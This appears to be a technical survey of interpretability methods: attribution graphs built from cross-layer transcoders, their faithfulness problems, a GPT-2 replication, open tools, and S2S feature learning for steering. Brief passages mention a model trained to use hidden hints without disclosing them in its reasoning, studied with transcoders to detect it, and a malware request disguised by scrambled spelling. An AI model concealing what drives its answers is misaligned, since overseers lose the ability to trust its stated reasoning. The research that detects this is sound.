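To explain what the original model did on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for that prompt. They run the original model and record the attention weights, the factors that rescale the residual stream, and the difference between each MLP's output and the CLT's prediction. They hold the attention weights and scaling factors fixed and add the differences back as constants, so the local replacement model gives exactly the same activations and output as the original.

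Fixing these quantities also makes the model much simpler. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold, so a feature's reading is an exact sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes, and the most likely next tokens. The edge from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

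$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} e_t \cdot J_l\, d_s^{\,l}.$$

Here $f_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature, $d_s^{\,l}$ is the vector it writes at layer $l$, and $e_t$ is the direction the later feature reads. The matrix $J_l$ sums all paths from the earlier feature to the later one through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The formula takes the link between two per-layer transcoder features and sums it over every layer where the earlier feature writes before the later one reads.

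A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges, $A^2$ gives the influence along two-step paths, $A^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

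By default, the pruning algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Pruning also works better than training the CLT to be extremely sparse. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 for their review *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025) and estimated that, for a given graph sparsity, the CLT should have about five to ten times as many active features as the pruned graph.

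The last step is to group related features by hand. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which Anthropic's research model completes with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced every grouping they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work.

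### A small graph with numbers

Suppose a model reads "(1984" and predicts a closing bracket. The graph has three features. Two are at layer 1, "open bracket" on the first token and "year" on the second. The third, "closing bracket due", is at layer 3 on the second token. It reads the direction (0.6, 0.8) and has a threshold of 1. For simplicity, all the scaling factors are 1.

"Open bracket" has strength 2 and writes (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0.5, 0) at layer 2, for a total of (1.5, 0). An attention head at layer 3 copies this to the second token with a weight of 0.5. The contribution to "closing bracket due" is therefore 2 × 0.5 × (1.5 × 0.6) = 0.9. The table lists all four contributions.

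| Source | Strength | Vector written before layer 3 | Attention weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open bracket" | 2 | (1.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "Year" | 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | none needed | 0.6 |
| Error at layer 2 | constant | (0.5, 0) | none needed | 0.3 |
| Embedding of "1984" | constant | (0, 0.25) | none needed | 0.2 |

The reading is 2.0, which is above the threshold, so "closing bracket due" has strength 2.0. Suppose this feature then adds 2.4 to the score of the closing bracket, and "year" adds another 0.6 directly. After rescaling, 80% of the input to the output comes from "closing bracket due" and 20% from "year". "Closing bracket due" itself gets 45% of its input from "open bracket", 30% from "year", 15% from the error and 10% from the embedding of "1984".

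A node's total influence is the product of the weights along each path to the output, summed over the paths. "Open bracket" has 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, and "year" has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.44, because it acts both directly and through "closing bracket due". The error node has 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. If each layer 1 feature gets all its input from its own token, the embedding of "(" has an influence of 0.36 and the embedding of "1984" has 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.52.

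The two embeddings together account for 0.88 of the influence on the output, and the error accounts for 0.12. Researchers call the embeddings' share the replacement score, because it measures how much of the output they can trace all the way back to the prompt. A related measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the most important nodes does not come from errors.

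### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which ones activate each feature. Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=".

The graph has parallel paths that compute different properties of the answer. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and features for numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of final digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On other paths, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to features for a sum of roughly 92. The paths converge on features for sums ending in 95, which promote the correct answer.

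Ameisen and colleagues compare the pair features to entries in a lookup table. These features exist partly because of a limit on what one feature can compute. A feature applies a threshold to the sum of its inputs. Suppose a single feature had to be active for every pair of numbers that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total inputs for these two sums would add up to the same amount as its total inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four numbers. At least one of the wrong sums would therefore also activate it. Pair features solve this problem by adding an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations.

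#### The intervention tests

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. They multiplied the strengths of the features in a supernode by −1, computed the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, and held those outputs fixed while the rest of the model ran. Adding a feature's vectors at each layer instead could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3.

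Suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 weakened the whole final-digit path but left the approximate-size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92. Suppressing the approximate-size features weakened the approximate-size path and left the final-digit path alone.

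These tests are stronger evidence for the division into separate paths than for individual edges. With attention weights held fixed, a direct edge will almost certainly pass, because it describes a linear effect that the intervention reproduces. We learn more from whether a change in one feature carries through a second feature to a third. The researchers also had to push features to negative values to change the answer. If the features captured the whole mechanism, setting them to zero should have been enough.

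Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point to evidence from other studies that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs show lookup tables. Sparse training rewards a dictionary for preserving information but not geometry, so a transcoder may break one curved structure into many separate features. The lookup tables could then predict the model's answers without describing its general method well.

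### How well the replacement works

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. The CLTs had from 300,000 to 10 million features in total for the research model and from 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%.

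When the largest CLT replaced the research model's MLPs, the resulting replacement model's top choice of next token matched the original model's in about 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement model is a poor substitute for the original, and most of the paper relies on the local version, whose output matches the original's by construction.

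At the same total number of features, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and two automated measures of interpretability. Both did much better than the model's own neurons with the weakly active ones removed. The gap between CLTs and per-layer transcoders was also large in the attribution graphs. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders, although the completeness scores were nearly equal at 0.80 and 0.78. Longer paths have more points where errors can enter, which lowers the replacement score even if each node is well explained.

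Comparing dictionaries with equal numbers of features favours the CLT, because each of its features has more weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared dictionaries with roughly equal numbers of weights on GPT-2 Small. CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores at a given sparsity, though the authors described the per-layer transcoders as not dramatically worse. Adding a skip connection to the per-layer transcoders reduced their reconstruction error without clearly improving the replacement score, perhaps because the connection also passes on errors from earlier layers.

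Training skip transcoders further to make the replacement model's predictions match GPT-2's reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20. It did not make the graphs explain more, since the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

To test whether the graphs predict what happens inside the model, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made more general changes to the activations and compared how the original model and the local replacement model responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a relative squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the response. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the response's direction.

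### What the graphs leave out

The graphs, like Dunefsky and colleagues' links, don't explain why an attention head attends to one token rather than another, which is the most serious limitation that Ameisen and colleagues describe.

For some prompts, this omits the entire explanation. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Attention heads that continue repeated sequences attend to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the prediction "Sally". When Haiku chose 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed a feature for the letter B and nothing about how the model recognised the date. The researchers found by hand three features that responded to correct answers and affected the choice, but much of the mechanism remained unclear.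 Later work has extended the graphs to attention, but nobody had reproduced that work on open models as of the 2025 review.

Errors can also block a trace, since an error node has no inputs. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace which text had triggered the features that led the model to refuse.

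Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when these are needed to explain the model's behavior. In Haiku, features for known people suppress features that represent being unable to answer. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher needs to know why the latter are inactive. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" can reveal the missing features, but only if the researcher already suspects what to compare.

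A single graph also describes a single prompt. In principle, the fixed links between features should give a more general picture, as they did in Dunefsky and colleagues' work on small transcoders. With millions of features, however, many strong links join features that are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, this was true even for a significant share of the very largest positive links. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the problem by weighting each link by how often and how strongly its two features are active together:

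$$V'_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

Here $V_{st}$ is the fixed link from feature $s$ to feature $t$. If the two features are never active together, the weighted link is zero. This weighting made the connections of one sample feature much easier to interpret, but it also removes links through which one feature reliably prevents another from activating, because such pairs are never active together.

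Reading the graphs also takes time. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of effort, and that even then the method captures only part of the computation.

### A replication on GPT-2

The interpretability company Goodfire tested whether a CLT would rediscover a mechanism that researchers had found by other means. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same kind of sentence in their work on transcoders.

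In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. The CLT averaged 79 active features per token and reached 59% token accuracy, which Goodfire considered consistent with Anthropic's results. Goodfire built a graph for the 1711 sentence, selected the features that most affected the top ten predictions, and measured how each feature changed the score of every possible final year for about 100 starting years.

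The CLT found many relevant features without the specially designed experiments of the original study. But some of the most influential features in its circuit hardly adjusted to the starting year, unlike the neurons in Hanna, Liu and Variengien's circuit. One at layer 8 promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Other features were extremely narrow. One had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14, and another only for 11.

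Several features had no clear counterpart in the earlier account. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons". Another promoted multiples of 5. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted small numbers, so it worked against the correct answer.

Part of the difference may come from the method. The 2023 study combined many prompts, whereas Goodfire chose its features from one, which made features tied to the number 11 more likely to appear. The researchers also measured each feature's direct effect on the output in isolation, although features interact in the full model. In ordinary text, some features behaved quite differently from what this measure suggested. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from sparse training, which may also produce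 lookup tables for addition.

### Do CLTs skip steps?

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement computes the output by the same steps as the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list. A CLT could likewise predict every MLP output correctly while using different steps from the MLPs.

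*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that training pushes CLTs towards mistakenly merging separate steps of a computation into one. Suppose the model computes an intermediate feature at layer 1 and uses it to compute a final feature at layer 2. A CLT can represent this with two features, one for each step. It can also use a single layer 1 feature that writes both the intermediate result and the final one, so the second step is missing from the graph.

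The sparsity penalty is lower for the shortcut. Let every vector have length 1, every active feature have strength 1, and $\lambda$ and $c$ both equal 1. Two separate features have a penalty of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. One feature that writes at both layers has a joined decoder vector of length √2, so its penalty is tanh(1.41) = 0.89. TopK has no penalty on decoder length, so the extra vector adds no penalty.

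#### A two-step circuit in one step

The researchers built a small network by hand to show that this can happen. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer has one neuron,

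$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features and used no second-layer features. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A feature can activate only on (1, −1, 1, −1), for example, because $a-b+c-d$ reaches 4 only there. The other four handled cases where a pair of inputs matched.

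The resulting graph runs directly from the inputs to the answer, but in the real network, deleting the second-layer neuron removes the answer entirely. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but they kept both steps because a first-layer transcoder cannot write to the second layer.

#### Evidence from language models

The researchers trained a CLT and a matching set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with about 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so GPT-2's activations alone did not explain the difference.

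They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on memorised text, sentences they had written, and sentences from the internet. With a public CLT, features in the first two layers accounted for nearly all the contributions. With the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across the layers. The two sets of dictionaries came from different training projects, so this comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2.

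Their most detailed example was the MIT software licence, in which Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contained features for forms of the word "sell" and features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, which connected the output mainly to very early features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

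The example shows that the choice of dictionary can change the explanation, but not which explanation is right, because nobody knows the true circuit. The researchers acknowledge that the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders, which the CLT correctly leaves out. This is less likely given that changing the verb features had a specific effect on text the model could not have memorised.

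#### Objections and contrary evidence

In the public discussion of the work, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers agreed that the test would be useful but did not accept this definition of unfaithfulness. Two multiplication procedures can give the same answer for every pair of numbers but use different steps.

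Another reader pointed out that a single MLP layer can solve the toy task, and asked whether the missing step mattered. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and that the original used two steps. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers saw the omission as a predictable result of the loss, but agreed that they needed more cases.

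The most direct remedy would be to penalise the summed lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, as the original crosscoder loss does. In the example above, the shortcut's penalty would then be tanh(2) = 0.96, still less than 1.52 because tanh levels off. A reader who tried a summed penalty on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Other proposals include limiting each feature to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

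The concentration in early layers is not universal, either. In training notes contributed to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues' review, Google DeepMind reported that the number of active CLT features generally rose through the model and dropped sharply only in the last few layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained CLTs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For tokens representing image patches, most of each layer's predicted MLP output came from that layer's own features, while for the token that summarises the whole image, the contributions came from many earlier layers.

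Anthropic's intervention tests don't show a clear disadvantage for CLTs either. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the activations, CLTs and per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the response about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer later, but the errors of the largest ones then grew slightly faster than those of CLTs. These averages could still hide skipped steps on particular prompts. The toy network shows that the loss can produce this mistake, but it's uncertain how often it happens in large models.

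This uncertainty affects how to read direct paths in a graph. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", researchers found that Gemma 2 2B activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also contained direct paths from Dallas to Austin, which may be real shortcuts in the model or may be created by the dictionary. Blocking the Texas information would help distinguish the two, because it should weaken the answer if the model depends on the intermediate step, even when the direct path stays in place.

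### Public tools and dictionaries

Most researchers outside Anthropic build attribution graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library released in 2025 by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues. It computes the graph for a prompt, displays it in a browser, and lets the user change features to test the result. The website Neuronpedia offers the same functions without installation, and its users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the 2025 review. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released separate libraries for training CLTs and building graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a newer library for both tasks.

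Pretrained CLTs are available for fewer models than per-layer transcoders are. The *circuit-tracer* library supports two CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 426,000 and 2.5 million features, one for Llama 3.2 1B, and one for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. It supports only per-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes CLTs for Gemma 3. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar applied these CLTs to a 1-billion-parameter model they had trained to use hidden hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning the hints in its written reasoning. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. The CLTs had learned their features from the original model, so Singhal and Kumar used them to look for unusual activity in the altered one.

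## Sparse-to-sparse learning: features trained to predict the next layer's features

Transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs are all trained to match dense vectors, such as activations or MLP outputs. The links between their features follow from the learned weights, but the training loss doesn't reward clear links. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) introduces S2S, a method that trains the links directly. The active features at one layer have to predict which features will be active at the next layer, and how strongly.

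### Training features on the model's output

S2S builds on end-to-end SAEs, which learn features from their effect on the model's predictions. An ordinary SAE uses its features for whatever reduces the reconstruction error, which may include variation that later layers ignore. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore dropped the reconstruction error. Instead, they turned the usual test of an SAE into its training loss. With the model's weights fixed, they compared its predictions with the SAE in place, $\hat{p}$, to its original predictions, $p$:

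$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{p},\, p) + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

This loss allows the SAE to output a vector that produces different activations in the later layers, as long as the model's predictions stay the same. To discourage that, a second version adds a penalty for the squared error in the activations at every later layer. The table compares three SAEs from the middle of GPT-2 Small that raise the model's prediction loss by similar amounts.

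| Training loss | L0 | Features in use | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained only on predictions needed fewer than half as many active features as the ordinary one. However, it caused much larger errors in the later layers' activations, and a second run from another random seed learned quite different features. Including the later layers in the loss largely solved both problems. Matching the final output is therefore not enough to determine the steps in between. CLTs have the same weakness when they merge two steps of a computation.

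SAEs can get much of the improvement in predictions from a brief change of loss at the end of training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction and switched to a mixture of KL divergence and reconstruction for only the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, this matched or beat using the mixture throughout at three of four sparsity levels. The SAEs trained on the mixture throughout did notably worse on several tests of how well features separate known concepts, despite similar cross-entropy. Karvonen suggests they may follow the model's computation more closely in ways that current tests don't measure, but he did not test this.

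Another precursor trains the links inside a single MLP. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty on the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features. With 32 active features on each side, there are at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 such derivatives per token. The penalty pushed many more of them close to zero and made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This method rewards few links, whereas S2S rewards accurate predictions from one layer to the next.

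### The two phases of S2S

Let $x^l$ be the residual stream entering layer $l$. Each layer has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f^l = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^l\, x^l + b_{\text{enc}}^l\big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l+1} = W_{\text{dec}}^l f^l + b_{\text{dec}}^l.$$

This is a transcoder for a whole layer, including attention, rather than for a single MLP. But the encoder reads only the current token's vector, so it can account for what attention will bring in from other tokens only where that vector helps predict it.

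In the first phase, 64 features are active on each token, and every layer except the last learns to predict the next layer's dense activation by minimising $\lVert \hat{x}^{l+1} - x^{l+1} \rVert_2^2$. The last layer has no next layer to predict, so its loss is the KL divergence between the original predictions and those computed from its decoder's output.

The second phase allows only 32 active features and trains one layer at a time, from the last to the first. The last layer keeps its KL loss. Each earlier layer predicts the next activation as before, passes that prediction through the next layer's encoder, and compares the resulting features with the real ones:

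$$\hat{f}^{l+1} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{l+1}\, \hat{x}^{l+1} + b_{\text{enc}}^{l+1}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}^l = \lVert \hat{f}^{l+1} - f^{l+1} \rVert_2^2.$$

The next layer's weights stay fixed during this step. Suppose only two features can be active at once, and the real activation gives "closing bracket due" a strength of 2.0 and "year" a strength of 1.0. The predicted activation gives "closing bracket due" 1.8 and "open bracket" 0.9. The loss is 0.2² for the wrong strength, 1.0² for the missing feature and 0.9² for the extra one, or 1.85 in total. An error in a direction that doesn't affect any of the next layer's features would add nothing to this loss, although it would have added to the loss in the first phase.

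Reducing the number of active features from 64 to 32 in the second phase makes a layer learn more in that phase, because with 64 in both phases it could keep most of its earlier solution. On GPT-2 Large, the KL divergence after inserting the predictions was 0.046 with the 64-then-32 schedule, 0.058 with 64 in both phases and 0.063 with 32 in both.

The prediction still passes through the dense vector $\hat{x}^{l+1}$, even though the features at both ends are sparse. A single matrix could map one set of features directly to the next, but Kaneko and colleagues argue that this would constrain the features too little. The matrix alone could relate the two layers, so the features would no longer need to describe the activation, and they would have no direction to write in the residual stream.

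### Measuring the links

To examine the links, Kaneko and colleagues multiply the next layer's encoder by the current layer's decoder:

$$M^l = W_{\text{enc}}^{l+1}\, W_{\text{dec}}^l.$$

They call this the correspondence matrix. Each entry is the same kind of dot product as the fixed links between transcoder features. The matrix leaves out the biases and the TopK step, so it shows possible influence, not what happens on a particular token.

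In the example below, "open bracket" writes (1, 0) and "year" writes (0, 1).

| Feature at the next layer | Direction read | Link from "open bracket" | Link from "year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bracket | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Year | (0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Closing bracket due | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| End of sentence | (0, −0.2) | 0 | −0.2 |

Two measures describe how concentrated each feature's links are. Both divide the absolute values in a column by their sum, which gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for "open bracket" and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for "year". The Top-5 ratio is the sum of the five largest shares in each column, averaged over all columns. It is always 1 when the next layer has only four features, as here, but a Top-1 ratio would be (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65.

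The effective rank takes the whole column into account. For shares $p_j$ it is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big),$$

which equals $n$ if a feature has $n$ equal links. It is about 1.4 for "open bracket" and 2.9 for "year", for an average of 2.1. A high Top-5 ratio and a low effective rank mean that most features have a few clear successors.

Another measure, $R^2$, uses the model's activity instead of the weights alone. A linear regression predicts the readings of all the next layer's features, before TopK, from the readings at the current layer. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the next layer's readings that the regression predicts on new text.

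### Results on eight models

Kaneko and colleagues tested S2S on three sizes of GPT-2, three Pythia models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared it with their own implementations of seven other methods, using 16 features per layer for each dimension of the residual stream. All methods trained on the same billion tokens, which S2S used twice. S2S took about 1.5 times as long to train as ordinary SAEs. The table gives averages over five training runs on GPT-2 Large. "Output KL" is the change in the model's predictions after replacing the activation at one layer, averaged over layers.

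| Method | Top-5 ratio | Effective rank | R² | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 51.2 | 0.286 | 0.095 |
| SAE | 0.231 | 45.1 | 0.313 | 0.088 |
| TopK SAE | 0.272 | 33.8 | 0.335 | 0.081 |
| Transcoder | 0.295 | 30.2 | 0.361 | 0.075 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 26.8 | 0.345 | 0.049 |
| CLT | 0.344 | 24.1 | 0.397 | 0.067 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 21.9 | 0.424 | 0.060 |
| S2S | 0.545 | 13.2 | 0.600 | 0.046 |

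S2S had the most concentrated links on every model, but its lead in preserving predictions was much smaller. Its mean output KL across the eight models was 0.048, compared with 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs, and S2S was significantly better than every other method on only three models. On Pythia-410M, end-to-end SAEs did better, with a KL of 0.053 against 0.056 for S2S.

Even a narrow lead for S2S is surprising, because an SAE can see the activation it reconstructs, while S2S has to predict it from the previous layer without seeing the other tokens. End-to-end SAEs also train directly on the model's predictions, which S2S does only at the last layer. Kaneko and colleagues think training backwards passes information about the output down through the chain of targets.

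They also removed the most active features and measured how much further the predictions moved from the original ones. KL divergence increased by an average of 0.216 for S2S and 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs, although the increase on Pythia-160M was larger for end-to-end SAEs. Removing other active features of similar strength had less effect, so the result does not depend only on how much activation they removed.

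The best evidence for using the sparse target comes from a control experiment on GPT-2 Large. Kaneko and colleagues started with the same model from the end of the first phase and trained it for the same additional amount with 32 active features, but kept the dense activation as the target. The Top-5 ratio reached only 0.314, and output KL was 0.068. The dense target left 13.7% of the next activation's variance unexplained, compared with 14.2% for S2S, so S2S produced clearer links with very little loss of accuracy.

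#### The shared encoder

One of the seven baselines uses the same encoder at every layer, with separate decoders, so feature 300, for example, reads the same direction everywhere. This baseline had the worst link scores and the worst output KL on all eight models. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that a common numbering doesn't produce meaningful links, because one encoder has to compromise between layers with different requirements.

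The result may not apply to shared dictionaries in general. Lawson and colleagues found that their multi-layer SAE, which shares both its encoder and decoder across layers, had about the same reconstruction error and effect on the model's loss as single-layer SAEs. They first rescaled the activations to a common mean and variance, a step the S2S preprint does not mention. Kaneko and colleagues also did not test RouteSAE, the shared dictionary of Shi and colleagues.

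### Steering with S2S features

Steering means changing a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. To steer sentiment, Kaneko and colleagues calculated how much more active each feature was on positive sentences than on negative ones. During generation, they added a multiple of these differences to the features at every layer. They did the same with true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can elicit common misconceptions from people and models.

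Any method can have a large effect if the steering is strong enough. They therefore adjusted the strength for each method until the predictions had a KL divergence of 0.05 per token from that method's own unsteered output. S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every baseline in 12 of them. The exception was sentiment on Pythia-160M, where end-to-end SAEs scored 0.158 and S2S scored 0.152.

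On GPT-2 Large, S2S changed the probability that a classifier assigned to positive sentiment by 0.197 on average, compared with 0.178 for crosscoders and 0.146 for SAEs. Training S2S from the first layer to the last lowered its figure to 0.174, and training in a random order lowered it to 0.160.

The TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret. The preprint reports an accuracy improvement of 0.498 on GPT-2 Large but doesn't give the accuracy before steering. If the number is a share of all questions, steering corrected about 81 of the 163 test questions, which would be a very large effect for such a small change in the predictions.

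Steering also provides little evidence that the links are correct, because the method adds a separate set of features at each layer and never uses the correspondence matrix to choose them. Better steering is evidence that the features are useful for control, but it could happen even if their links to the next layer were wrong.

### How much the link scores show

The second phase of training predicts the next layer's features by applying this layer's decoder and then the next layer's encoder. The correspondence matrix is the product of those two sets of weights, so S2S has an advantage on any score based on the matrix. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and treat steering and feature removal as their main independent evidence.

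The scores also penalize methods with other aims. If the "year" feature has no clear successor in a CLT, for example, the reason may be that CLTs are designed to avoid copying features across layers.

Two controls, averaged over the eight models, show what else can raise the scores. The first uses the current layer's activation, unchanged, as its prediction of the next layer's activation. The second uses the direct matrix from one layer's features to the next layer's, without the dense vector.

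| Method | Top-5 ratio | R² | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change between layers | undefined | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| Direct matrix | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
| S2S | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.048 |

The direct matrix has by far the most concentrated links, but it predicts the next layer's readings no better than doing nothing. Concentrated links are therefore easy to produce and can be meaningless. The comparison also supports passing the prediction through a dense vector.

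Predicting no change between layers already gives an $R^2$ more than half that of S2S, because each layer changes the residual stream only a little. Ordinary SAEs average about 0.31 over the eight models, slightly below this baseline. Lawson and colleagues found that neighbouring activations are more alike in larger models, so a higher $R^2$ in a larger model could be due to this similarity rather than a better dictionary.

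$R^2$ also doesn't test whether each feature has a particular successor. With 16 readings for every dimension of the activation, a regression can usually recover the whole activation from the readings before TopK, whichever features the dictionary has learned, and use it to make the prediction. The score then depends mostly on which directions the next layer's features read.

Even the size of the Top-5 ratios needs explaining. GPT-2 Large's residual stream has 1,280 dimensions, so each column of the matrix has 16 × 1,280 = 20,480 entries. Two random unit vectors in that space have an average absolute dot product of about 0.022, so 20,480 of these products add up to about 457. Five perfect matches would then account for only about 1% of the column's sum, and the effective rank would be in the thousands.

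The preprint reports 23% and an effective rank of 45 even for ordinary SAEs, which are not trained to have clear links. These figures could be right, because learned directions aren't random and the encoder's directions can differ greatly in length. But the preprint does not discuss the gap, and nobody has yet checked it in an independent replication.

A test on an untrained model would also help. Farnik and colleagues applied their method to a transformer with randomised weights and found that its links were much less sparse than the trained model's, which suggests that training created some of the structure. Kaneko and colleagues did not run this test, so part of the concentration in S2S could come from the method itself.

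### Following a feature through the layers

Kaneko and colleagues followed individual features through GPT-2 Large by taking the strongest link at each step. One feature at layer 14 responded to praise such as "excellent performance". The strongest links from there to layer 17 had shares of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27. In other chains, a feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it, and two features for attributing statements merged. The largest share for a local syntax feature fell gradually from 0.17 to 0.07, leaving it without a clear successor.

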